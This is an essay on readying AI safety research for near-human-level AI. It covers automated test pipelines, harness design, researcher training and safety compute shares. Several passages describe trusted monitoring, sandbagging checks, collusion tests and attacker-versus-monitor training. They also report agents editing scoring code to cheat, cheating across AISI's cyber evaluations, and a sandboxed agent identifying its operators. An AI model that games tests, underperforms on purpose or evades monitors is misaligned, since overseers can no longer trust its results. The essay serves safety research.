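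Fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, while practical needs had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking". Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text has made better progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

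Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to whether AGI goes well, and using experiments to measure progress.

These decisions show how nearsightedness affects proposals. Someone who spent 2024 writing a hundred detailed projects for fully reverse-engineering a model would now find that two of the leading teams had other priorities. The decisions don't show that the old agenda was wrong or that AI couldn't complete it later. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* contrasts interpretability, which can be useful soon, with theory that can't.

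The new horizon is long compared with the companies' own plans. An 18-month project that starts in December 2026 will end in June 2028, three months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. If OpenAI succeeds, AI may be able to take up the older, more ambitious agenda around the time the new projects end. The researchers who set that agenda aside could make its work much easier by writing down which approaches failed and why, and which questions they would have studied next.

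## Software tools and automated pipelines

An agent with a good research question still needs software to run experiments, keep records and score its results. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes two kinds of work people could hand over once this software exists. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a process that people designed, such as writing a thousand test scenarios to a fixed recipe. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including choosing the ideas. In April 2025, Hobbhahn thought AI could already run many safety pipelines but was much more sceptical that it could do research.

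Hobbhahn's ideal is a pipeline that improves safety as soon as someone plugs in a new model, just as an AI code editor gets better at coding the day a new model comes out. Hobbhahn guesses that most developers already have pipelines like this for capabilities. For example, they might use each finished model to train a much smaller one that is almost as good.

Using a model for safety work takes more care, because the model might be untrustworthy. In trusted monitoring, one of Hobbhahn's examples, a model that people have reason to trust watches another model. Before the new model arrives, people prepare tests for serious misalignment, tests of whether it would collude with the model it watches, and a way to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in tests. They also prepare the work it will do, such as attacking the developer's safeguards to find weaknesses. When the model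 arrives, they check for sandbagging first, since the other results mean little if the model is holding back. Next they establish that they can trust it as a monitor, or at least that a smaller model they already trust can watch it. Then they run the misalignment tests and put it to work.

### Generating tests with Bloom

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a working pipeline, an open-source tool from Anthropic that turns a description of a behaviour into a set of tests. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model acts to preserve itself. Bloom works in four stages:

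1. **Understanding.** An agent reads the researcher's description, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of how the behaviour might appear and why it matters.
2. **Ideation.** The agent invents detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each one includes a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model.
3. **Rollout.** An agent acts out the scenarios, playing the user and making up the responses of any tools the model calls. Each conversation ends when the model shows the behaviour or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
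4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

The researcher still has to describe the behaviour precisely, read some sample conversations and adjust the settings until the tests match what she meant. Gupta and colleagues produced tests for four behaviours in only a few days and ran them on 16 models.

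In a test of ten quirks, Bloom clearly separated models instructed to show the quirk from the same models without the instruction in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. The best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. But nobody had told the quirky models to hide their quirks, so these results provide little evidence about whether Bloom would catch a model that hides its behaviour.

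A new model can serve in this pipeline as the model under test or as one of the agents doing the testing. Changing the tester can change the results a lot. When GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, the average scores of one odd model and its ordinary counterpart differed by only about 1 point, compared with about 6 for other testers. A team that switches to a new tester therefore needs to retest some old models, or it may conclude that a new model is safer when the tester is just weaker.

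Hobbhahn imagines taking this much further, with agents that build complex environments instead of short conversations, draw on more human expertise, maintain a million scenarios around the clock and, finally, choose which threats to test for. Hobbhahn thinks building tests is a narrower skill than AI research, so specialised agents might manage it at least one model generation before agents can do that research.

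### What a billion dollars could buy

Hobbhahn asks which safety method would predictably improve safety if people spent $1 billion of computing power on it. Pretraining already works this way for capabilities, because developers can forecast how much a larger training run will improve a model. Many safety methods don't scale like this. For example, writing a better specification of how a model should behave might help, but spending a thousand times as much on it wouldn't keep producing gains.

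One candidate is to train monitors against an attacker model. The attacker keeps learning to get harmless stand-ins for harmful actions past the monitor, and the monitor keeps learning to catch them. Hobbhahn thinks that with the right set-up, someone could spend more than $1 million on this and see the monitor steadily improve.

A funder could test such an idea fairly cheaply. Hobbhahn suggests giving a small organisation $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run would cost twice as much as the one before, up to $200,000. If safety improved smoothly with spending, the funder would pay for larger runs. This seems a sensible start, but getting from $200,000 to $1 billion takes more than 12 further doublings, and the pattern could break at any of them.

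Another way to spend the money is to let agents search for longer, and the August study by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence about this. In its ten main runs, agents reached on average about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Two runs lasted a week, and each used 12 agents with eight powerful processors apiece, or about 16,000 processor-hours. The agents in these runs tried to fix ten failures at once, and a score of 20 means roughly that they closed a fifth of the gap on each. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the best score was 11 after two hours, 17 after a day, 18 after three days and 22 at the end. On a 72-billion-parameter model, the best score reached 39 on the third day, and none of the last 112 submissions beat it.

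So spending far more on the same search would probably waste money that could go to work on other failures. These results don't rule out a method that scales well, since the agents were looking for new methods under a fixed training budget. But neither study shows that such a method exists.

### Five projects from 2025

In 2025, a group of safety researchers published a list of projects, each taking between a week and three months, that would help coding agents run safety experiments. Agents at the time made small mistakes with popular software such as PyTorch, which developers use to build and train models. They often misunderstood how little-known interpretability libraries worked as a whole, because they had seen far less of these libraries in training.

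The first two projects would make information easier to find. A program could gather a library's code into a single file for the agent to read, though the full file might be enormous and trimming it might leave out something important. People could also generate documentation that coding tools can index and search. The safety libraries the group tried either had no such documentation or had it in a format the tool couldn't use well.

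The third project was to write guides based on agents' mistakes. Agents repeated errors because they remembered nothing from one session to the next. To make a guide, an agent would attempt typical tasks with the library, record what it had misunderstood and save code that worked. Someone would then test whether the guide helped a fresh agent with a new task.

The fourth was to build sandboxes, ready-made programming environments in which an agent can change only the part under study. The group had seen agents edit the code that scores their work without being asked. An agent may do this to cheat, but it can also accidentally change what a test measures while trying to fix an error message. Locking the scoring code prevents both kinds of edit.

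The last project was a benchmark of safety-research tasks, ranging from writing one short function to replicating a whole paper. The group thought this should probably be done first, because without it people would struggle to tell whether the other tools were useful.

### Which of the problems remain

Agents now seem to need much less help finding their way around a codebase. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (February 2026) tested files that explain a software project to an agent, and found that they made four coding agents take more steps and cost more without significantly changing how often the agents succeeded. The agents generally followed the instructions in the files, but the files didn't work as overviews of the code.

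*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents failed because they designed features badly or connected the parts wrongly, and more information about the project didn't fix that. Neither study tested interpretability libraries or the exact tools on the 2025 list, but together they suggest that single-file summaries, and probably indexed documentation, are a poor use of a safety researcher's time.

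Engineering is less of an obstacle than it was. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which agents got six days, thousands of dollars of computing power and the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

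Guides are still useful, at least for specialised work. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents short packages of instructions, sometimes with code or examples, for 87 tasks. Human-written packages raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 29 points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering, which models already know well from their training. Work with interpretability libraries may be closer to the science tasks, because models have seen so little of these libraries. Packages with at most three parts did better than exhaustive ones.

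When agents wrote their own guides before starting the tasks, they did 8 to 11.5 points worse than with no guides at all. Sometimes the guides presented errors as fact, and sometimes the agents never found the guides. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had an agent revise guides after studying records of earlier attempts, much as the 2025 list had proposed. With these guides, agents completed 60.7% of 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% with human-written guides. That lead is fewer than four tasks, but the method is useful even if it only matches human-written guides. Safety researchers probably don't need to write many guides by hand now. They could save records of agents failing with their software and have the newest model turn those records into a guide.

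Locked scoring code matters more now that agents are better at exploiting tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay suggested treating a metric like published software, with numbered versions, a public record of every change, and rewards for anyone who raises a score without making the model safer.

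Sandboxes can also leak information about who is running them. An open-source agent called OpenClaw, which AISI ran in a sandbox, identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research, even though AISI had already taken countermeasures. A model that can learn this much can probably also tell that it is in a test.

### Which parts of a harness matter

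The software around an agent, which gives it tools, memory and scores, is called a harness. Chen and colleagues removed parts of theirs one at a time while agents worked on sycophancy, and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

| Harness | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey of earlier research | 29.4% |
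| No internet and no survey | 20.7% |

Agents that could see one another's results did better than agents that couldn't, and the survey seemed to help too. In the table, agents also did better without the internet. But each figure comes from a single run, and when Chen and colleagues repeated a run, the results varied by more than the differences in the table. The experiment suggests what to test next but doesn't establish which parts are necessary.

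In the April study, Wen and colleagues also found that agents did best when the software shared results by copying everyone's findings into each agent's own sandbox. Local copies let agents come across useful results by browsing, whereas with a searchable database they found only what they thought to look for.

Wen and colleagues also tried making agents follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a quick check, doing the full training and analysing the results. Agents did worse with this workflow than without one. When following it, they would rush a doubtful hypothesis into a full experiment, while agents left to themselves would first run a small, quick test. The team saw this in development runs and didn't confirm it at full scale.

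The August harness still imposed a lot of structure. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and the system froze the paper so the agent couldn't change its explanation after seeing the result. This might slow agents down, but it lets people understand what the agents tried. Some rules are worth keeping for that reason, even if agents would score higher without them.

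### Research software released in 2026

Anthropic released the sandbox, datasets, baseline methods and code from the April study, so other groups can work on weak-to-strong supervision without repeating the preparation. AISI has published much more of the general equipment. Its toolkit for testing models, Inspect, has been open source since May 2024 and comes with a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026, AISI added an *Engineering Playbook* covering the systems around the tests, in five layers:

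- *Evaluate* is the testing framework itself.
- *Isolate* keeps untrusted code contained, with stronger barriers for riskier work.
- *Connect* records and limits researchers' use of commercial models.
- *Run* gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- *Scale* lets them run the largest openly available models on supercomputers.

Apollo Research tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". AISI chose to publicise this remark, but Apollo's switch is still decent evidence that shared tools can save an experienced team months.

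Other AISI releases help with the checking that people still have to do. Inspect Scout analyses the records of agents' work. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains that these records can show why an agent failed as well as how often. Transect helps evaluators follow a long piece of work and check their interpretation against the record. Another tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending tests once the results are precise or stable enough.

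### Tools that soon go out of date

The next model may not need tools and pipelines built now. Hobbhahn largely accepts this objection but still wants the head start. Anthropic's experience shows how quickly parts of a harness can become useless.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a harness, built by one of the company's engineers, in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator worked together to produce complete applications. Anthropic reports that an earlier version regularly replaced the working agent with a fresh one, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared what it treated as its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the replacements. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer had to divide the work into short stages. The planner was still useful, but the evaluator was worth using only on tasks near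 the limit of what the model could do alone. Anthropic therefore treats deciding what to remove as models improve as a part of harness design.

Such tools can be worth a lot while they last. The engineer asked Opus 4.5 for a program for making video games. The full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but its games were playable, while the single agent's didn't respond to the controls. In SkillsBench, guides raised Claude Opus 4.7's success rate by 11 points, while upgrading to Opus 4.8 without guides raised it by less than 4, so the older model with guides did better than the newer one without them. Opus 4.8 still gained 8 points from the guides, so one upgrade hadn't made them obsolete.

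A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay, who was raising money to build tools like these, thought setting everything up could take more than two years. That estimate may have been reasonable in 2025, but agents can now do much of the engineering. People should compare a tool's build time with its useful life, both of which are getting shorter.

Some parts of a software tool should last longer than others. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that separates the record of an agent's work, the harness that runs the agent, and the sandbox where its code runs. Developers can replace any one of these without rebuilding the others. The service also keeps passwords and access keys where code written by the agent can't reach them. Giving the agent a key with limited powers would be simpler, but it would mean assuming the model isn't clever enough to misuse it.

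Software that makes up for a model's weaknesses loses its value as the model improves, while software that records, contains or scores the model's work becomes more necessary. Safety researchers could therefore prioritize the second kind, though it still needs maintenance, as AISI's trouble with OpenClaw shows.

### Help for capabilities research

These tools could also speed up capabilities research, which would shorten the window. The 2025 list rated this risk as low because its projects mostly help agents use neglected safety libraries, whereas capabilities researchers use popular software that agents already know. The SkillsBench results fit this argument, since guides helped most with work that models had seen little of in training.

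The argument applies to a guide to a particular library, but not to the method for producing guides. Tao and colleagues also used their method to help an agent speed up the code that AI models run on. On three test problems, the agent's code ran an average of 1.62 times as fast as the standard version. Chen and colleagues' harness could also serve capabilities research if someone replaced its safety benchmarks with mathematics or coding tests. Hobbhahn says that a pipeline for making tests can, with slight changes, make training environments. Developers also need complex environments to train more capable agents, so that pipeline might be the most useful one for them to copy.

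Some people keep their plans private for this reason, including the commenter who was raising money for safety tools and had held back an early proposal for a start-up. But secrecy means other safety groups have to build the same things again. It also achieves little if the leading developers already have better versions, as Hobbhahn suspects they do. An outside group's general-purpose harness would probably help smaller developers more than the leaders.

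The safest tools to publish are those with little use outside safety, such as guides to interpretability libraries, tests for collusion between models, and checks for sandbagging. Safety researchers also have less reason to build general harnesses, since AI companies have far more engineers working on them.

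## Trained researchers

Someone still has to choose what the agents work on, build the tests and decide whether to believe the results. These jobs take longer to learn than running experiments does, and few people can teach them.

### What people do once agents run the experiments

In the August study, Chen and colleagues put much of their own effort into the tests. They screened at least 40 benchmarks by hand, which meant reading roughly 2,000 questions and answers, plus whatever they read for benchmarks they rejected.

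The agents also left 1,601 short papers on their methods. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. A researcher in this position has to be good at guessing which few deserve a careful look.

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas and running tests to designing the tests. If agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers can spend more time on vague, risky projects that need human judgement. But the team doubts that people need much "research taste", meaning the ability to spot a promising direction in advance. If taste just means picking directions that turn out to work, trying many may do equally well. This is plausible when a trial takes an afternoon and a computer scores the result, but much less so for conceptual research, where a bad choice of problem might go unnoticed for years.

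Employers expect research taste to matter more. MATS runs a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Technical organisations mostly wanted "Iterators", who can quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. But most of them expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily experiments. A programme that trains people for today's vacancies may therefore be preparing them for work that employers expect to give to AI agents.

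It is also hard to predict who will be good at the new job. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 fellowship. MATS (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's selection data, found that a coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. The full applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

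### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as policy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. In the author's model, the technical workforce grows by about 21% a year and the non-technical workforce by about 30%.

These figures are rough, since the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and then made an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter thought the count might be 50% to 100% too low, because the author's estimates for past years keep going up. The 21% may also be too low, because the model gives every organisation its present staff from the year it was founded, which exaggerates the field's past size.

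The number of safety researchers depends on who counts as one. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models' behaviour through ordinary training, mostly in the AI companies' post-training teams. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

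There are far more newcomers than new jobs. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At the growth rates above, a field of 1,100 people adds about 280 posts a year, or one for every seven to nine graduates. Even if the field is twice as big as that count, it adds only about one post for every four graduates. Some graduates will replace people who leave, and others already have jobs to go back to, but the field doesn't seem to be short of beginners.

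According to MATS's interviewees, the field is short of senior people to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few newcomers before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need hardly any supervision, and promising beginners can't get the jobs that would give them experience.

### What the training programmes offer and achieve

The two best-known programmes are short. MATS ran for 10 weeks in autumn 2026, when it began taking three cohorts a year instead of two. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic planned a pilot with 10 to 15 fellows, and Anthropic now reports more than 200 since early 2025. The programmes advertise roughly the following support for each fellow on a technical project:

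| Programme | Length | Stipend per month | Computing budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 | up to $16,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $16,700 | $15,000 |

The Anthropic stipend comes from a listing by the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, which gives it as $3,850 a week.

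Many alumni of these programmes go on to work in AI safety, according to the programmes' own figures. MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have cofounded AI safety start-ups. Anthropic says that over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of past fellows have joined the company to work full-time on safety.

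The first figure has some outside support. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked at 647 people from nine fellowships and also found about 80% working in AI safety. He calls this result rough because he decided quickly, and without a formal definition, who counted as working in AI safety. His sample also leaves out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, and he put around 4.5% at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

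None of these figures measure how many people would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published any comparison group. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field another way.

In the audit, Thomas-Walters proposes using the programmes' existing scores to compare the last applicants to get in with those who just missed out. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and that its biggest results, such as new organisations, typically appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends. Kidd also opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose fellows by lottery, arguing that weaker fellows would waste top mentors' time. That is a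 reasonable objection to a lottery, but the proposed comparison uses past applicants and wouldn't change who gets in. MATS now seems interested in measuring this too, since the job in its *Impact Analyst* advert includes estimating the marginal value of fellows and mentors.

For the period of near-human-level AI, it matters a lot whether a fellowship teaches people something or mainly helps them get hired. In a survey of MATS alumni, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with useful professional connections. A better CV may help the right person get a job sooner, but it doesn't make anyone better at supervising AI agents.

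### Why people recruited late add little

MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 programme in early September 2026, and the programme ends seven months later, in April. Anthropic's schedule is about as long, with an October deadline, a January start and four months of work. If an organisation starts hiring only when the window opens, and the window lasts a year, its new researchers will finish training with about five months left.

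They also take up their teachers' time, which is worth more during the window than before it. The following example uses invented numbers and measures research output in months of work by an experienced person without AI. Selection takes three months and training four. Without agents, a newcomer would do a quarter as much research as an experienced researcher during training and half as much afterwards. Agents multiply an experienced researcher's output by five and a newcomer's by two. Teaching the newcomer takes a fifth of a mentor's time during training and a tenth afterwards.

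In each month of training, the newcomer adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 months of research, but her mentor loses 0.2 × 5 = 1. After four months, she has cost the organisation 2 months of research. From then on, she adds 1 month of research every month and costs 0.5. Her net contribution over the whole window depends heavily on its length:

| Length of window | Recruited when it opens | Trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
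| 9 months | −1 month of research | 4.5 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 months | 6 months |
| 36 months | 12.5 months | 18 months |

It takes until the eleventh month for the late recruit to produce as much research as her mentor gave up to train her. If she trains before the window, her mentor gives up almost no research, because a mentor without AI agents gets much less done in the same time.

This result depends on agents helping experienced people more than newcomers. If agents made newcomers five times as productive too, someone recruited at the start of a one-year window would contribute 11 months of research, and someone trained beforehand would contribute 24. Early training would still be better, but late recruits would be well worth having.

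The example leaves out the time people spend communicating. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and 15 people form 105. Fred Brooks described this problem in 1975, when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Agents can replace some of this communication by keeping records that everyone can search. But people still have to agree on what a surprising result means and what to do about it, and that gets harder as the group grows.

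Some jobs take much longer to learn than a fellowship lasts. Turning a safety idea into part of a commercial model usually requires years of software engineering experience, according to MATS, and nobody can learn the work outside the leading companies. People in policy need to know how government institutions work in practice, which they learn more from mentors and internships than from reading. MATS interviewed fewer people about policy, so this finding is less certain. If it is right, nobody can train a good policy team after the window opens.

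### How well people supervise agents

MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than junior ones. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix, whereas juniors often accept the code and someone has to rewrite it later. These are impressions, and supervising software work isn't quite the same as supervising research, but they support the assumption that agents help experienced people more.

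Even experienced people don't always gain from AI. In a METR trial that Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, software developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. Cotra didn't expect this to remain true, and agents have improved a lot since then. The trial is still a good reason to measure how well people supervise agents instead of assuming they do it well.

Experience doesn't guarantee that people will anticipate cheating, either. Leike was one of the five people who wrote the April study, and the agents' tricks surprised them. In that study and at Arcadia Impact, people found out what the agents were doing through checks that didn't rely on the score. A newcomer could probably learn in weeks to do such checks, such as testing every discovery on new data, even if good judgement about research takes years.

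People can practise several parts of the job now. Wen and colleagues released their sandbox, so a trainee could write down how she expects agents to cheat, let them run in it for a day, and see what she missed. She could also search research records for cheating planted by someone else, as Li and colleagues had AI monitors do. To practise designing tests, she could build one and have a colleague's agents try to pass it by cheating.

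Choosing problems is harder to practise, because researchers usually wait months to find out whether they chose well. Agents could shorten the wait for some kinds of research. Wen and colleagues suggest that researchers ask agents how well a direction would do with a given amount of computing power, or which details of a method matter most. A trainee could predict the answers to twenty such questions and learn within a week how many she got right. She might learn in a few months what used to take years, though only about questions that an experiment can settle.

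Three months may also be too short for a mentor to judge a trainee. MATS's interviewees said fellowships of that length often fail to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. They wanted longer assessments under realistic conditions, which a trainee would get by running her own team of agents for six months.

### Whether to pay for people or for AI

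Some people think funders should now put much more money into AI labour. In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn argues that funders should strongly encourage safety work that can spend over $100 million on computing power or access to AI models. He wants them to aim to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two to three years, which today's researchers could hardly spend by themselves.

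Prices seem to support this. At the August study's rates, an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's. The stipend for one Anthropic fellow is about $67,000 over four months, more than three times the cost of the whole April experiment. Agents also need no visas or office space, and they will probably be better next year. If human starting ideas already bring no gain on problems that a computer can score, a funder might reasonably ask why it should train more people to have such ideas.

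But Wen and colleagues did part of Anthropic's April experiment in the company's fellowship for new researchers, and Chen and colleagues did the August one during the fellowship. The money spent on fellows helped produce the tests and software that made the cheap agents useful. Experience also carried over, since Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the April study, is an author of the August one too. Two successes are weak evidence about the average fellow, and Anthropic's fellows have unusually good mentors. But the two studies do show that new people can help build automated research within months, at least when experienced researchers work closely with them.

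Hourly prices are also a poor guide to what a group should spend money on next, because that depends on what limits its progress. A group with hundreds of unchecked results would gain more from another person who can tell which ones are real than from more agents.

The programmes are already moving towards a mixture. MATS's computing budget was 80% of the stipend in summer 2026 and will be up to two and a half times the stipend in winter 2027. This seems a good way to train people for the period of near-human-level AI, because a fellow with $16,000 a month to spend on experiments has to learn how to use a lot of AI labour.

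Hobbhahn's argument is stronger against expanding the intake of beginners. With 2,000 or more people finishing fellowships each year, funding another hundred places would probably achieve less than spending the same money on agents for researchers who already know how to use them. But Kidd says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and MATS doesn't pay its mentors. A funder could pay for agents and assistants to take over some of a mentor's other work, so that she can teach two more people before the period of near-human-level AI begins.

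## Readiness of companies, funders and governments

Even well-trained researchers with good tests depend on other people to decide whether to give them the newest model, pay for computing power and let them publish their findings. Institutional readiness means making these decisions, and securing the access and resources they involve, in advance. For example, a company is ready if it has already decided how much AI labour will go to safety and who can stop a training run.

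### How much AI labour safety gets

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the companies' plans to use AI for safety fail, the most likely reason is that the companies never seriously try. Cotra sees no figures in the plans for how much AI or human labour would go to safety once AI is speeding up AI research, when competitive pressure will be greatest. A company might have AI labour equal to 100,000 very smart people and use the equivalent of 100 on safety, which could be more than its human safety staff but only a thousandth of its AI labour.

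Wiblin had expected Cotra to name the difficulty of alignment as the biggest obstacle. Cotra thinks AIs might be misaligned and deliberately help only with capabilities, but considers this less likely. Cotra is fairly optimistic about getting useful work out of early systems by restricting and monitoring them. If Cotra is right, the biggest obstacle is a decision that managers can make early.

Wiblin also worried that a company might spend a short window debating whether to act. Large corporations are bad at abrupt changes, so Cotra wants companies to gradually raise the share of resources that goes to safety as AI improves. Ideally they would also report how much of their human labour, internal AI use and fine-tuning effort goes to safety and how much to capabilities.

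One company, Anthropic, has since published part of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research took about 12%.

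Six percent of Cotra's 100,000 workers would be 6,000, far better than 100, but the 6% figure is a share of computing power over one week, not of labour. How much of the AI-driven research was about safety is also unknown. If that share was also 6%, AI-driven safety research would have used only about 0.7% of the research computing power. The strategy depends most on the actual percentage, which can't be calculated from the two published totals.

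The 6% is also only a measurement and doesn't commit Anthropic to any future share. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow the frontier, but this is a conditional prediction. A simple firm commitment could be to double the share every four months, which would take a company from 6% to 48% in a year. If the company reported the share each time, outsiders would notice a missed doubling after four months.

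OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model activity being monitored. The company didn't disclose what share of its total computing power it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. Monitoring may keep models correctable for longer, but it isn't alignment research, and this 20% is separate from the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023.

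Without such disclosures, outsiders have to guess. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort companies' publications by title into safety, capabilities and other work. This sorting is a poor substitute for disclosure, because titles don't show how many people or processors a project used, and companies publish different things. The analysis includes a warning against comparing Google DeepMind's index of papers with the blog posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

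### Where the computing power would come from

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether a company that wants more computing power for safety research should take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but the company also spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. Which choice is better depends on how much customers would gain from finishing the frontier system. If they would gain a lot, the company should take computing power only from customers; otherwise, it should cut capabilities research as well.

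In the model's main case, moving customers' computing power to safety early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how much a given amount of computing power improves safety, which nobody knows. A more useful result is that committing to a fixed share before knowing which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This weakens one excuse a company might give for not committing, that it doesn't yet know what the researchers would do with their share.

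Taking computing power from customers has two drawbacks. If, as Greenblatt imagined, customers would get almost nothing once AI could automate AI research, there would be little left to take. Outside safety researchers are also customers, so a company that cut customers' access would need to exempt them.

A company that commits alone may also fall behind. Wiblin suggested a contract in which every leading company spends, say, 50% of its computing power on safety, so that none falls behind the others. Cotra expects such a contract to face big antitrust problems, though a government might help coordinate it. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research.

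Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint safety standards body and hope to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could at least agree on a common way to count safety work. Fixing each member's share would probably raise the antitrust problem again.

Someone would also have to check companies' figures on how they use their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, including its processor-hours and the type of work. They would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals. In one example, capabilities research normally takes 66% of a company's computing power. When the company is holding back, capabilities research takes 20% and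 customers get 51%.

Dean and Larsen argue that this basic method isn't robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to look for loopholes. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That is accurate enough to confirm a drop from 66% to 20%. But if they mean six percentage points, the error is as big as the safety share Anthropic reported. So auditors could probably enforce a ceiling on capabilities research before they could enforce a small minimum for safety research.

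### Plans written for the period

In its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. The company therefore wants an "anytime" approach, made up of safety measures it could put in place quickly whenever it had to. This favours measures that fit easily into how developers already train models, even if they are imperfect, over methods with stronger theoretical guarantees that might not be ready.

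The approach also assumes that capabilities won't make large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. The company can then test its measures on each generation and plan only for the next few. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, so the paper allows for AI taking over more safety tasks if people have too little time to notice and respond to problems.

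Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a broader plan, *The Checklist*, in 2024. It divides the work into three "chapters" according to how capable the best models are. The plan reflected discussions inside Anthropic but did not commit the company to anything.

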